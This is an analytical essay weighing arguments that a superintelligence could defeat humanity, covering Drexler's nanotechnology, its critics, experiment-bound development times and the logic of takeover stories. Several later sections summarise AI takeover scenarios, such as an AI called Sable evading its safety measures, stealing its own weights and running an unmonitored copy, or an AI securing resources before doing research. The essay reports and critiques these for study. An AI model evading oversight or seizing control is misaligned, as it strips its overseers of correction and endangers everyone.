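We can roughly check the figure of 236 against his published numbers. A respirocyte holds 1.51 billion oxygen molecules in about half a cubic micron. A red cell has 270 million haemoglobin molecules, each carrying four oxygen molecules, in roughly 90 cubic microns. The respirocyte therefore holds about 240 times as much oxygen for its size. If we count only the quarter of its oxygen that a red cell releases, the ratio is nearly 1,000. The figure of 236 seems to compare full loads and so understate the difference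 in delivery.

The safety margin is less generous than it first appears. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the vessel as able to tolerate 100,000 atmospheres, which would make 1,000 a hundredfold margin. Freitas gives 100,000 atmospheres as a conservative working stress for flawless diamond or sapphire, so it is a limit on the material in the wall. The stress in a thin spherical wall is greater than the pressure of the gas inside:

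**stress = pressure × radius / (2 × wall thickness)**

For a sphere with a radius of 500 nanometres and a wall 10 nanometres thick, the stress is 25 times the pressure, or 25,000 atmospheres. That leaves a fourfold margin. A thicker wall or internal bracing would increase the margin. Freitas's design has honeycomb supports and thick internal walls, but the margin depends on details that the hundredfold figure does not include.

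If the exact design failed because its tanks leaked above 100 atmospheres, someone could run them at that pressure, and they would still hold about 24 times as much oxygen as red cells do. A different shape or material might recover the lost capacity. To show that no artificial carrier could greatly outperform blood, a sceptic would have to rule out every design, not just one. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, inventors had produced many unworkable aircraft designs by the end of the seventeenth century, but aeroplanes were still possible.

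This reasoning is weaker when the alternatives share a weakness. If 20 designs each had an independent 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 88 percent. If all 20 also required assembling diamond atom by atom, and this had only a 50 percent chance of being possible, that chance would fall to 44 percent, and adding more designs of the same type could never raise it above 50 percent. Freitas took his pumps from Drexler's *Nanosystems*, so a basic error in that book would affect his design too. High-pressure tanks without pumps wouldn't be enough, because according to Freitas they would soon run out of oxygen and upset the blood's carbon dioxide balance.

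### When caution runs in both directions

Whether an assumption is cautious depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. Someone who wants to show that a machine can work at least as well as claimed should assume that the task is harder than it probably is, while someone who wants to show that a machine can never work faster than a certain speed should assume that conditions are as favorable as possible.

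Freitas mixed the two when he estimated how quickly self-copying machines could spread across the Earth. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he calculated that machines about a micron wide, powered by sunlight and built from elements in the air, could block out the sky and consume all living things in less than three days. He took this to be an upper bound on their speed.

But Freitas had taken one assumption from *Nanosystems*, where Drexler supposed that a single hit by radiation would disable a machine. Pessimism was appropriate in that book because Drexler was trying to show that his designs would work even under harsh conditions. From this assumption, Freitas concluded that most of each machine's mass would have to be shielding, and a heavier machine takes longer to copy itself. If machines could survive a few hits, they could be lighter and spread faster than his supposed maximum.

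The result isn't a lower bound either, because other assumptions in the calculation favoured speed. If one assumption could make the estimate ten times too slow and another ten times too fast, the true figure could be higher or lower. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the real limit might be three hours or thirty days, but almost certainly not three years.

### The dispute over *Nanosystems*

The machines in Drexler's *Nanosystems* depend on mechanosynthesis, the use of a machine to bring reactive molecules together in exactly the right place. Drexler claimed that such machines could position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre and assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. The book analyses vibration from heat, misplaced molecules, friction and radiation damage, and has an appendix on the difference between upper and lower bounds.

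Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such assembly was impossible because of "fat fingers". He reasoned that any fingers that handle atoms must also be made of atoms, so there would be no room for all the fingers needed to control a reaction. As A Medley of Potpourri's *K. Eric Drexler* (2018) recounts, Smalley later argued that the machines would have to resemble enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and could therefore work only in water. He and Drexler debated whether such assembly was possible in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

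Drexler called both objections straw men. He answered the point about water by quoting the chemist Alexander Klibanov, who wrote in 1994 that using enzymes in organic solvents removes several obstacles. In a much later AI Prospects article, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler explains that his machines would hold reactive molecules and limit how those molecules move, so that ordinary chemical bonding happened where a designer wanted it. They would not pick up individual atoms.

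Smalley's objection about fingers is strong against machines that grip one atom at a time, but Drexler doesn't propose those, and ribosomes join molecules precisely without such fingers. Klibanov's work refutes the general claim that enzymes need to be surrounded by water. But it doesn't follow that anyone could build diamond this way, since Drexler still has to show that specific reactions would work reliably on specific surfaces.

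The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty focused on that problem. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, published on Soft Machines, Jones calls Drexler's *Nanosystems* careful and finds no obvious violation of physical law in it. But he thinks many vital components are still "black boxes", because Drexler specifies what they would do without fully working out how they would do it. He also thinks supporters underestimate Brownian motion and the strong forces between surfaces at this scale, especially in machines meant to work at ordinary temperatures.

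In comments on the same page from around 2005, Moriarty emphasised that atoms at the surface of a solid often rearrange themselves, so the surface a tool meets may not match the designer's drawing. He credited Drexler with a good choice of material, since diamond coated with hydrogen is one of the few surfaces that avoid this, but he expected similar problems in every proposed system. He also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated even one of the book's mechanosynthetic steps in a laboratory.

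These criticisms weaken the claim to a lower bound without refuting it. A cautious value for the strength of diamond is easy to choose, because people have measured diamond. It is harder to know what counts as a cautious assumption about a reaction nobody has tried or a component nobody has designed in detail. A safety margin can protect against an error in a known quantity, but not against a step that doesn't work.

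The US National Academies reviewed the question in 2006 at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the reviewers identified no specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations. But they concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They found the work hard to judge because it was neither conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, nor conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. They recommended funding experiments to test the idea. Drexler regards this recommendation as favourable, while Open Philanthropy considers the report inconclusive on feasibility.

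In the mid-2010s Open Philanthropy briefly investigated atomically precise manufacturing, relying mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. It found little consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation of its feasibility. Most of the people interviewed thought some form of it was possible in principle, but they disagreed about the range of materials and about whether people could use soft, protein-like machines to build hard ones. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, reporting no evidence in peer-reviewed work that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy notes that the Royal Society's report devoted only two pages to the subject and seemed to address an earlier, less detailed version of Drexler's idea.

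In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that physical law allows manufacturing far beyond today's, and he thinks that little in Drexler's *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. But he argues that Drexler's method has almost nothing to do with how soon people will acquire these abilities. He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that one to three centuries remained. A reader replied that this estimate was reasonable if humans did the work, but that machine intelligence could speed it up.

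Drexler now thinks AI has removed one of the main obstacles. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins as the first molecular machinery, which people could then use to make better machinery. Protein design proved extremely difficult for four decades. In the AI Prospects article, he argues that programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein will fold into, and newer systems that generate protein designs have reopened this path. He still describes a long chain of developments ahead, with several more generations of materials and devices. Success with proteins is also what critics doubted least. Jones's main doubt is about the later change from soft machines to hard ones, and better protein design has so far provided little direct evidence about that change.

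### Clarke's law

Yudkowsky and Soares support their optimism about what is physically possible with a rule from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke wrote that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" who says something is possible is almost certainly right, but one who says something is impossible is very probably wrong. Smalley was a distinguished scientist, so the rule would count against his claim of impossibility.

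History contains many confident denials that later looked foolish, but collecting such examples makes Clarke's rule look more reliable than it is. If a scientist says that nobody will ever build a certain machine, an inventor can prove the scientist wrong by building it, but no event can prove the scientist right, because someone might always build it later. Building the machine would also prove right anyone who had said it was possible, while failure to build it so far would never prove them wrong. A list of cases settled by events would therefore support Clarke even if scientists were usually right about what is impossible.

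Suppose scientists have declared 1,000 things impossible and were right about 900. Of the other 100, inventors have so far achieved 40. Someone who collects only the settled cases will find 40 mistakes and no correct judgments, an apparent error rate of 100 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

Physics can settle some claims that a technology is impossible without waiting to see whether anyone builds it. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines, and chemists were right that no ordinary reagent turns lead into gold. A fair test of Clarke's rule would include these correct claims, but collections of failed predictions rarely do.

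Yudkowsky and Soares apply the rule only to concrete tasks that the laws of physics are known to permit, and where any method will do. These conditions make the rule much more plausible, but it can't help decide whether physics and chemistry permit Drexler's machines, because it applies only after someone has answered that question.

It is better to ask what a claim of impossibility assumes. In his lecture, Feynman did this for the electron microscope, which could then distinguish details about one nanometre apart. Theorists had proved that this was close to the limit for lenses whose fields were symmetrical around an axis and constant in time. Feynman replied that "in every theorem there are assumptions" and asked why the field had to be symmetrical. In the late 1990s, engineers corrected the lenses' errors with asymmetrical fields, which the theorem did not cover, and the best electron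 microscopes can now distinguish details less than a tenth of a nanometre apart.

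## From physically possible to built in time

Nearly forty years passed between Feynman's question about electron lenses and the first lenses that corrected the error. He was right that a better microscope was possible, but he could not have predicted from his reasoning whether building one would take four years or four hundred. Premise 2 of the argument, that the agent could build T in time, depends on knowing how long development would take, and critics attack it more than any other premise.

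### Why a lower bound contains no date

We can know that physics permits at least a certain level of performance without knowing which arrangement of atoms would reach it, what tools could make that arrangement, or how many attempts would fail first.

Suppose someone opens a lock with six dials, each numbered 0 to 9, out of our sight. We then know that one of the million possible combinations works, but not which one. A person who tries them in random order will need about 500,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, that person can turn all six together through the ten digits, note where each one clicks, and open the lock almost at once. Someone who finds the combination in the manufacturer's records needs only one attempt. We are equally sure in all three cases that the lock can be opened, but the time it takes depends on how much each attempt reveals and how much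 the person already knows. Most of the dispute over premise 2 is about those two things.

Nuclear fusion is the usual example of a technology that is physically possible but slow to arrive. Physicists have long understood how fusion releases energy in the Sun, but commercial fusion power has seemed about 20 years away for decades. Forecasts for nanotechnology have also been too early. In 1995 Drexler gave a rough date of 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. These misses are a reason to distrust dates that people infer from the physics, though they aren't evidence against the physics itself.

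### What happened in the laboratory

The most detailed criticism of premise 2 comes from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal and simulates materials at the nanoscale. Yudkowsky coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for microscopic machines made of diamond-like material that would copy themselves using sunlight and air. In 2023 titotal looked for the science behind the phrase and found that the closest real research was on building diamond by mechanosynthesis.

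Freitas and Merkle led the main project, the Nanofactory Collaboration, from the early 2000s. They planned to make a prototype, assemble complex structures, run many assemblers in parallel and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Nearly everyone involved worked on theory. One study simulated a tool with two germanium atoms at its tip, which would carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. In the simulation, the carbon bonded readily to the surface, but pulling the tool away took energy, and the carbon could reach a lower-energy state by coming away with the tool. The germanium tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium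 tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Nobody could do the experiment needed to settle the disagreement.

Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental one. He told titotal that his group had spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poorly resolved images of its surface. Much of the trouble came from the probe. An experimenter working on silicon can restore a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface, but one working on diamond has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and succeeded in operating an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force, but it never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

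Researchers have been able to move single atoms with scanning probes since about 1990, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. In the 33 years after that, Moriarty said, nobody had used such probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Experimenters mostly push or slide atoms across a surface, and picking one up and putting it down reliably is much harder. Moriarty thought the machines Yudkowsky described were a very long way off. titotal guessed that they would take at least 60 years at the current pace, if anyone could build them at all.

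This is strong evidence of how far people have got, but weaker evidence of how hard the task is. One team tried for ten months with little money, and Drexler had chosen diamond as a demanding test case, so the work might have gone better with an easier material. Chemists have made a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and sets it down elsewhere, though it runs on changes in acidity rather than mechanical force. Still, researchers had spent years calculating the best tool without anticipating that they would barely be able to see the surface they wanted to build on.

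### How far calculation can replace experiment

If a superintelligence could simulate every atom exactly, it could do its failed experiments inside a computer. The relevant equations of quantum mechanics are well known, but solving them exactly is another matter. The state of N electrons depends on all their positions at once. If a programmer divides space into K points along each of its three dimensions, the number of values to store is

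**K³ᴺ**

A sodium atom and a chlorine atom have 28 electrons in total, and a wavefunction describing them has three dimensions for each electron. Storing it on a grid with ten points in each dimension would take 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A faster thinker with the same computers would still need that many values to use this method.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons instead of tracking every combination of their positions. It gives good answers for many materials, but high-quality calculations can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Its error can also exceed the energy difference that decides whether a reaction happens. When it does, a chemist has to run the reaction to find out.

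Defenders of premise 2 reply that nobody needs the exact solution. A superintelligence might invent better approximations, check fast methods against slower, more accurate ones, and use measurements already on the internet. It could also choose molecules whose behavior is easy to predict. Chip designers simulate a single transistor in great detail, then treat it as a standard part when they design a circuit with millions of them. A designer of nanomachines could do the same with a small set of building blocks. These shortcuts would greatly reduce the calculation, but somebody would still have to find the building blocks and confirm that they behave as the simulation predicts.

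Yudkowsky recalls being told in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could do so for specially chosen proteins, but AlphaFold, which is far from superintelligent, went on to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general. This is a reason to be cautious about arguments that rely on the difficulty of a calculation. But AlphaFold learned from a large database of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and no comparable database exists for reactions on diamond surfaces. The example shows how far a program can go once the measurements exist, but not how quickly an AI could obtain them in a field that lacks them.

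### Working the first time, from what is already known

Some critics argue that a new kind of nanomachine could not work on the first attempt. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have measured every component on it, but no catalogue of measured components exists for self-copying nanomachines.

If a machine has 50 new parts, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of working as designed, all 50 will work only about 8 percent of the time. Raising each part's chance to 99.9 percent raises that figure to 95 percent. To succeed at the first attempt, a designer must therefore either predict almost perfectly how the parts will behave or make the machine tolerate failures and uncertainty, as an engineer can design a pipe that delivers water reliably without predicting the turbulence inside it. But engineers usually learn which designs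 tolerate failure by watching some of them fail.

A related objection is that the necessary facts aren't in the scientific literature. Published results on nanoscale phenomena come from different laboratories, with different equipment and technicians. A superintelligence could list every theory consistent with those results, perhaps including the true one, but it would not know which was true. Trying 10,000 designs at once might not help if all of them depended on the same missing measurement.

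The standard reply is that clever people have found information in unlikely places. Nineteenth-century scientists learned what the Sun consists of from dark lines at particular colours in sunlight, which they interpreted by heating known elements in a laboratory and comparing the light. Someone in the sixteenth century might have said that nobody could learn this without going to the Sun. Both sides can use this example, because the existing data contained far more information than anyone had supposed, but people still needed new experiments to interpret them.

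### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would sometimes have to wait. Another page of their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

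They argue that research is less constrained than shopping, because better thinking can reduce the need for tests. An AI might notice that old observations contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several experiments in one and separate the results afterwards. It could also build equipment that speeds up later experiments. They suggest a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI doesn't have to wait for humans to carry out each instruction. If ten theories remained, the AI might skip the test and design a device that works whichever theory is true.

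Some of their examples are more convincing than others. Astronomers first tested Einstein's theory of general relativity on new data in 1919, more than three years after he completed it, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Physicists who took that seriously had little reason to wait for the 1919 test. But the theory left almost nothing to adjust once Einstein had written it down, so a single precise number could support it strongly. A designer choosing among thousands of possible molecular tools needs facts about each one, and no single observation is likely to supply them all.

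They also mention space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch and therefore take great care to get right. This shows that people can substitute planning for trial and error when errors have serious consequences. But engineers test a probe's parts extensively on the ground, so much of the trial and error happens before launch.

The Human Genome Project provides the closest measurement of the effect. According to If Anyone Builds It, the project's planners expected it to take 15 years, and it finished two years early. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. That is a large acceleration, and an AI might achieve a larger one. But the researchers needed the preceding decade to develop those methods, and they always knew what a correct result would look like.

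On nanotechnology, the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says only that testing probably wouldn't take "all that long", and gives no number of experiments. It also cites the book's claim that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, but how much that speed would help depends on how many experiments are needed.

### How many rounds, and how long each one takes

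Both sides agree that some experiments are necessary and that an AI would need fewer of them than people do. They disagree about how many rounds of real-world experiment remain after the AI has done all the thinking it can, and how long each round takes. A round here means designing a test, carrying it out and using the result to design the next one. If R is the number of rounds that must follow one another, t the time for each test, h the time a human would spend thinking between tests and s the AI's advantage in speed, then

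**total time = R × (t + h/s)**

As s grows, the total falls toward R × t but never below it. If a human would think for a week between tests, as in the table, an AI 10,000 times faster needs about a minute.

| How the 200 rounds are arranged | Designer | Length of each test | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | Human | One week | 7.7 years |
| One after another | AI | One week | 3.8 years |
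| One after another | AI | One day | 6.6 months |
| 20 parallel lines of 10 rounds | AI | One week | 10 weeks |
| 20 parallel lines of 10 rounds | AI | One day | 10 days |

If a project's time is split evenly between thinking and testing, thinking 10,000 times faster only halves the total, because the tests take as long as before. However fast the designer thinks, 200 consecutive week-long rounds of testing take nearly four years. The same 200 rounds take ten weeks if they divide into 20 independent lines of 10 rounds each, run in parallel. The total depends on whether each result is needed to choose the next test. An AI can try 20 candidate materials side by side, but it can't test the second stage of a machine that doesn't yet have a working first stage.

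Nobody knows R for molecular nanotechnology. One of titotal's readers sensibly suggested spreading the uncertainty over many orders of magnitude. For example, if R were equally likely to be 1–10 rounds, 10–100, 100–1,000 or 1,000–10,000, an agent with time for 100 rounds would have a 50 percent chance of finishing. Making experiments ten times faster would give it time for 1,000 rounds and raise that chance to 75 percent, but success would still be uncertain.

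The same reader guessed that a million cooperating superintelligences, with an obedient nation working for them, would have about a 50 percent chance of building some kind of very powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5 percent chance of building one that used diamond. titotal was more than 95 percent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but doubted that anyone could assemble enough laboratories on Earth to invent it in a year. Both admitted they were guessing. They largely agreed about the physics, so their disagreement was almost entirely about premise 2.

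Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* proposes a way to make guesses about development times more useful. A researcher would define one technology precisely and fix some assumptions about the AI, such as the number of copies, their speed and the equipment they control. The researcher would then estimate how long development would take. When estimates differ, this would at least show which assumption caused the disagreement.

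The answer also depends on how much time the agent has. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, titotal's minimum of 60 years would shrink to six, and Hanson's one to three centuries to between 10 and 30 years. Even those times would be too long for an AI with a lead of only a few months. The speedup could also vary widely around the tenfold average, since fields that depend on slow experiments would presumably gain less than those that depend on thought.

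### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Recent results in mathematics show what AI can do when it hardly has to wait for the physical world. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed that summer. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

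Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This makes a round in mathematics very short. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution.

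Human checking has been slower and has already found problems. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said that about half the results had been published without full verification. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the proofs to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors that might be serious.

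A formal proof can differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study, led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did not match the written proof, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a genuine solution. Human understanding also lags behind formal verification. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human yet understood it or almost any of the other proofs.

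On 26 October, OpenAI announced further results, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that the models produced the proof on 18 October and the disproof on 16 October, and that each had a Lean version the next day. Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the researchers who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis are examining the disproof, though they and their colleague stress that their involvement does not certify it. OpenAI also claimed a proof that certain quantum field theories exist, but a committee of physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until its members are convinced.

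Even if many of the unchecked proofs fail, these results make it hard to maintain that AI can't produce original ideas quickly. They strengthen the support for the thinking half of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim but add little for the testing half. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but no program can certify in the same way that the assumptions in a chemical simulation match a real surface.

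Failed attempts also take unusually little time in mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so its 372 successes are roughly 9 percent of attempts. When an attempt takes hours of computing, a failure rate of 91 percent hardly matters. If each attempt took a week in a laboratory and attempts had to run one after another, the average wait for a success would be about 11 weeks, and a machine that needed 20 such successes in sequence would take more than four years.

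### Laboratory science, where nature has to answer

In laboratory science it can be harder to tell how much an AI has contributed. Suppose a model identified a new enzyme after reading the unpublished results of a group that had studied it for years. The time the model needed would show little about how long the discovery would have taken without the group's experiments.

Automated laboratories give a better idea of how quickly a machine can run rounds. The operators of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in 2023 that it had tried 355 recipes for inorganic compounds in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 41 of its 58 targets. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had not found any new materials, partly because its automatic analysis had misidentified some of the products. Robots had sped up the experiments, but interpreting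 the results correctly was still a problem. A more capable AI might well do that better.

The A-Lab mixes and heats powders, which is routine work for robots. Nobody has an equivalent laboratory for assembling machines atom by atom, and Moriarty's team couldn't keep a probe tip usable on diamond for long. An AI would first have to develop equipment that shortens each round of experiments, and developing it would also take rounds of experiments. The AI might do better to begin with proteins. By 2008 some companies advertised a 72-hour turnaround for making molecules to order, and at that speed 200 consecutive rounds would take about 20 months.

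### Taking control first and doing the research later

A superintelligence that needed ten years of experiments would have a reason to secure that time first. Some writers who expect an AI takeover argue that it could first gain money, computers and human help by ordinary methods, such as those Karnofsky describes. It could then prevent people from building rivals and do its research at whatever pace the experiments allowed.

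Critics reply that the delay would matter a great deal. Until an AI has technology that replaces human industry, it depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. If it destroyed civilisation before then, the electricity grid might fail within days. It would therefore have to keep the economy running or automate it, which could take months or years. During that time, developers could study the AI, governments could watch for unusual laboratory work, and anyone helping it might reveal what it was doing. A newer system might also replace it.

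Defenders of the takeover argument think an AI could survive with much less. Solar panels last for decades, houses and data centres contain huge numbers of usable chips, and robots could repair one another. Chip factories are complicated partly because competition rewards low cost, so an AI with no competitors could use slower machines that are easier to build. No one has tested whether a small group of robots could maintain itself this way, and today's robots rely on parts from around the world.

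If an AI could build T only after defeating humanity, it could not use T during the conflict, and the floor that T would have provided does not apply. The conclusion that humanity loses must then rest on what the AI could do with money, computers and human help.

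## What a detailed takeover story shows, and what refuting it shows

An AI that had to take over using money, computers and human help would need a plan lasting months or years. People who think this could happen often present such a plan as a story, and critics then attack the steps they find least believable. How much either side proves depends on what the storyteller claimed the story would show.

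### What authors say their stories are

*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, includes a short takeover story. An AI gets onto the internet and persuades or pays someone to do some laboratory work without knowing who they are working for. That work lets the AI build molecular machines, which multiply, spread around the world and attack everybody at once. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" and isn't predicting these events. He chose nanotechnology because people have already analysed its physical limits in some detail.

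A story with several uncertain steps can't easily serve as a lower bound on what an AI could do, because the bound holds only if the AI could do what the story describes. If there is a one in three chance that every step would work, there is only a one in three chance that the bound holds. Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly about what physics permits, and titotal's account of the diamond experiments is a reason to doubt that an AI could build the machines in time.

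Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the supplement to their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that they deliberately wrote the takeover story in Part II so that the AI has no general ability to manufacture things atom by atom. In Kraus's summary, an AI called Sable evades its safety measures and steals its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. It invents microscopic self-copying factories only after that. Someone who rejects molecular nanotechnology can therefore dismiss the end of the story but still has to address the takeover.

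In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares describe the ending, in Chapter 9, as their "best guess according to what's physically possible". They call the particular technologies speculative, but think it is much easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits, whatever technologies it used. Adler's review, which shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the exact steps of a takeover among the things Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know.

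Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues went further in *AI 2027* (2025), a dated scenario that they present as their best guess about the coming years. They consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. In one of the scenario's two endings, people hand so much of the economy to AIs that the AIs no longer need them, and the AIs then kill everyone. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, instead offers five scenarios as "jumping-off points" for testing whether a policy would hold up in very different futures.

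| Story | How its authors present it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | A lower bound | Evidence that an AI couldn't build the machines in time |
| Part II of the 2025 book | A takeover without atomic manufacturing | Evidence that people would notice and stop it |
| Chapter 9 of the 2025 book | A best guess at the physical limits | Evidence that the limits are much lower |
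| *AI 2027* | A best guess at events and dates | Dates that pass without the events |
| The five scenarios | Aids to planning | Evidence that they don't help planners |

Kokotajlo and Alexander will have made a poor forecast if the events they predicted for 2027 don't happen, but that won't weaken Yudkowsky's lower bound, because he gave no date. Readers can mistake a lower bound for a forecast and conclude that Yudkowsky expects one peculiar sequence of events.

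### Why detail persuades

Every step an author adds to a story makes the whole story less likely. If five things must happen, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33**

Kraus's summary of what Sable does has about nine steps, ending with the launch of space probes. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance of all nine is 13 percent. Even at 95 percent each, it is 63 percent.

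People often find a story more believable as it gains detail, when they should find it less so. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described an imaginary woman called Linda, who was 31 and outspoken, had studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

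Professional forecasters did no better. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 of them to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Some considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, while others considered a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. An invasion gives the two governments a reason to break off relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Forecasters who saw the shorter question could have thought of Poland or any other cause, but they had no prompt to do so.

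Some critics of the Linda experiment think that many students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That misreading can't easily explain the forecasters' answers, since each forecaster saw only one version of the question. The error becomes less common when people count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25 percent made the same error. A reader of a gripping takeover story might ask in how many of 100 possible futures all of it would happen.

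Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. He gave Trump an even chance of surviving each, which made his chance of winning the nomination about 2 percent, and Trump won it. One surprise doesn't prove the estimate was unreasonable. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should rise. Likewise, an AI that had already outwitted its developers would be more likely to outwit other people.

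Multiplying the steps' probabilities also ignores the AI's ability to improvise. If the AI has a second, independent way to complete each of the five steps, also with an 80 percent chance of success, each step fails only 4 percent of the time and the whole plan succeeds 82 percent of the time instead of 33. A plan that succeeds through a backup departs from the original story but reaches the same ending. The improvement disappears if the first failure alerts people who can shut the AI down.

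A careful story can show that its steps fit together and that none is known to be impossible. Someone who says that no AI could ever take over should become less certain after hearing a story that survives scrutiny. But the story can't show that events would go that way, and a person who already assumed there were many possible routes should barely change their mind after hearing one described.

### Adding up the methods

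Some people who worry about AI also object to detailed takeover stories. In *For FAI* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI), a LessWrong post from around 2013, someone working in materials science called nanotechnology a burdensome detail, meaning one that makes a story more convincing but less probable. The poster still thought AI was dangerous, and that an AI smarter than any human could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and making friends. One commenter replied that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen or more possible technologies, so at least one would probably work.

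The reply is easy to put into numbers. If n methods are independent and each has a probability p of working, then

**P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a superintelligence had ten independent methods of takeover, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 65 percent. If a critic then proved that one of them could not work, the chance for the other nine would still be about 61 percent. The critic may be completely right about that method, but refuting it lowers the overall chance by only about four percentage points.

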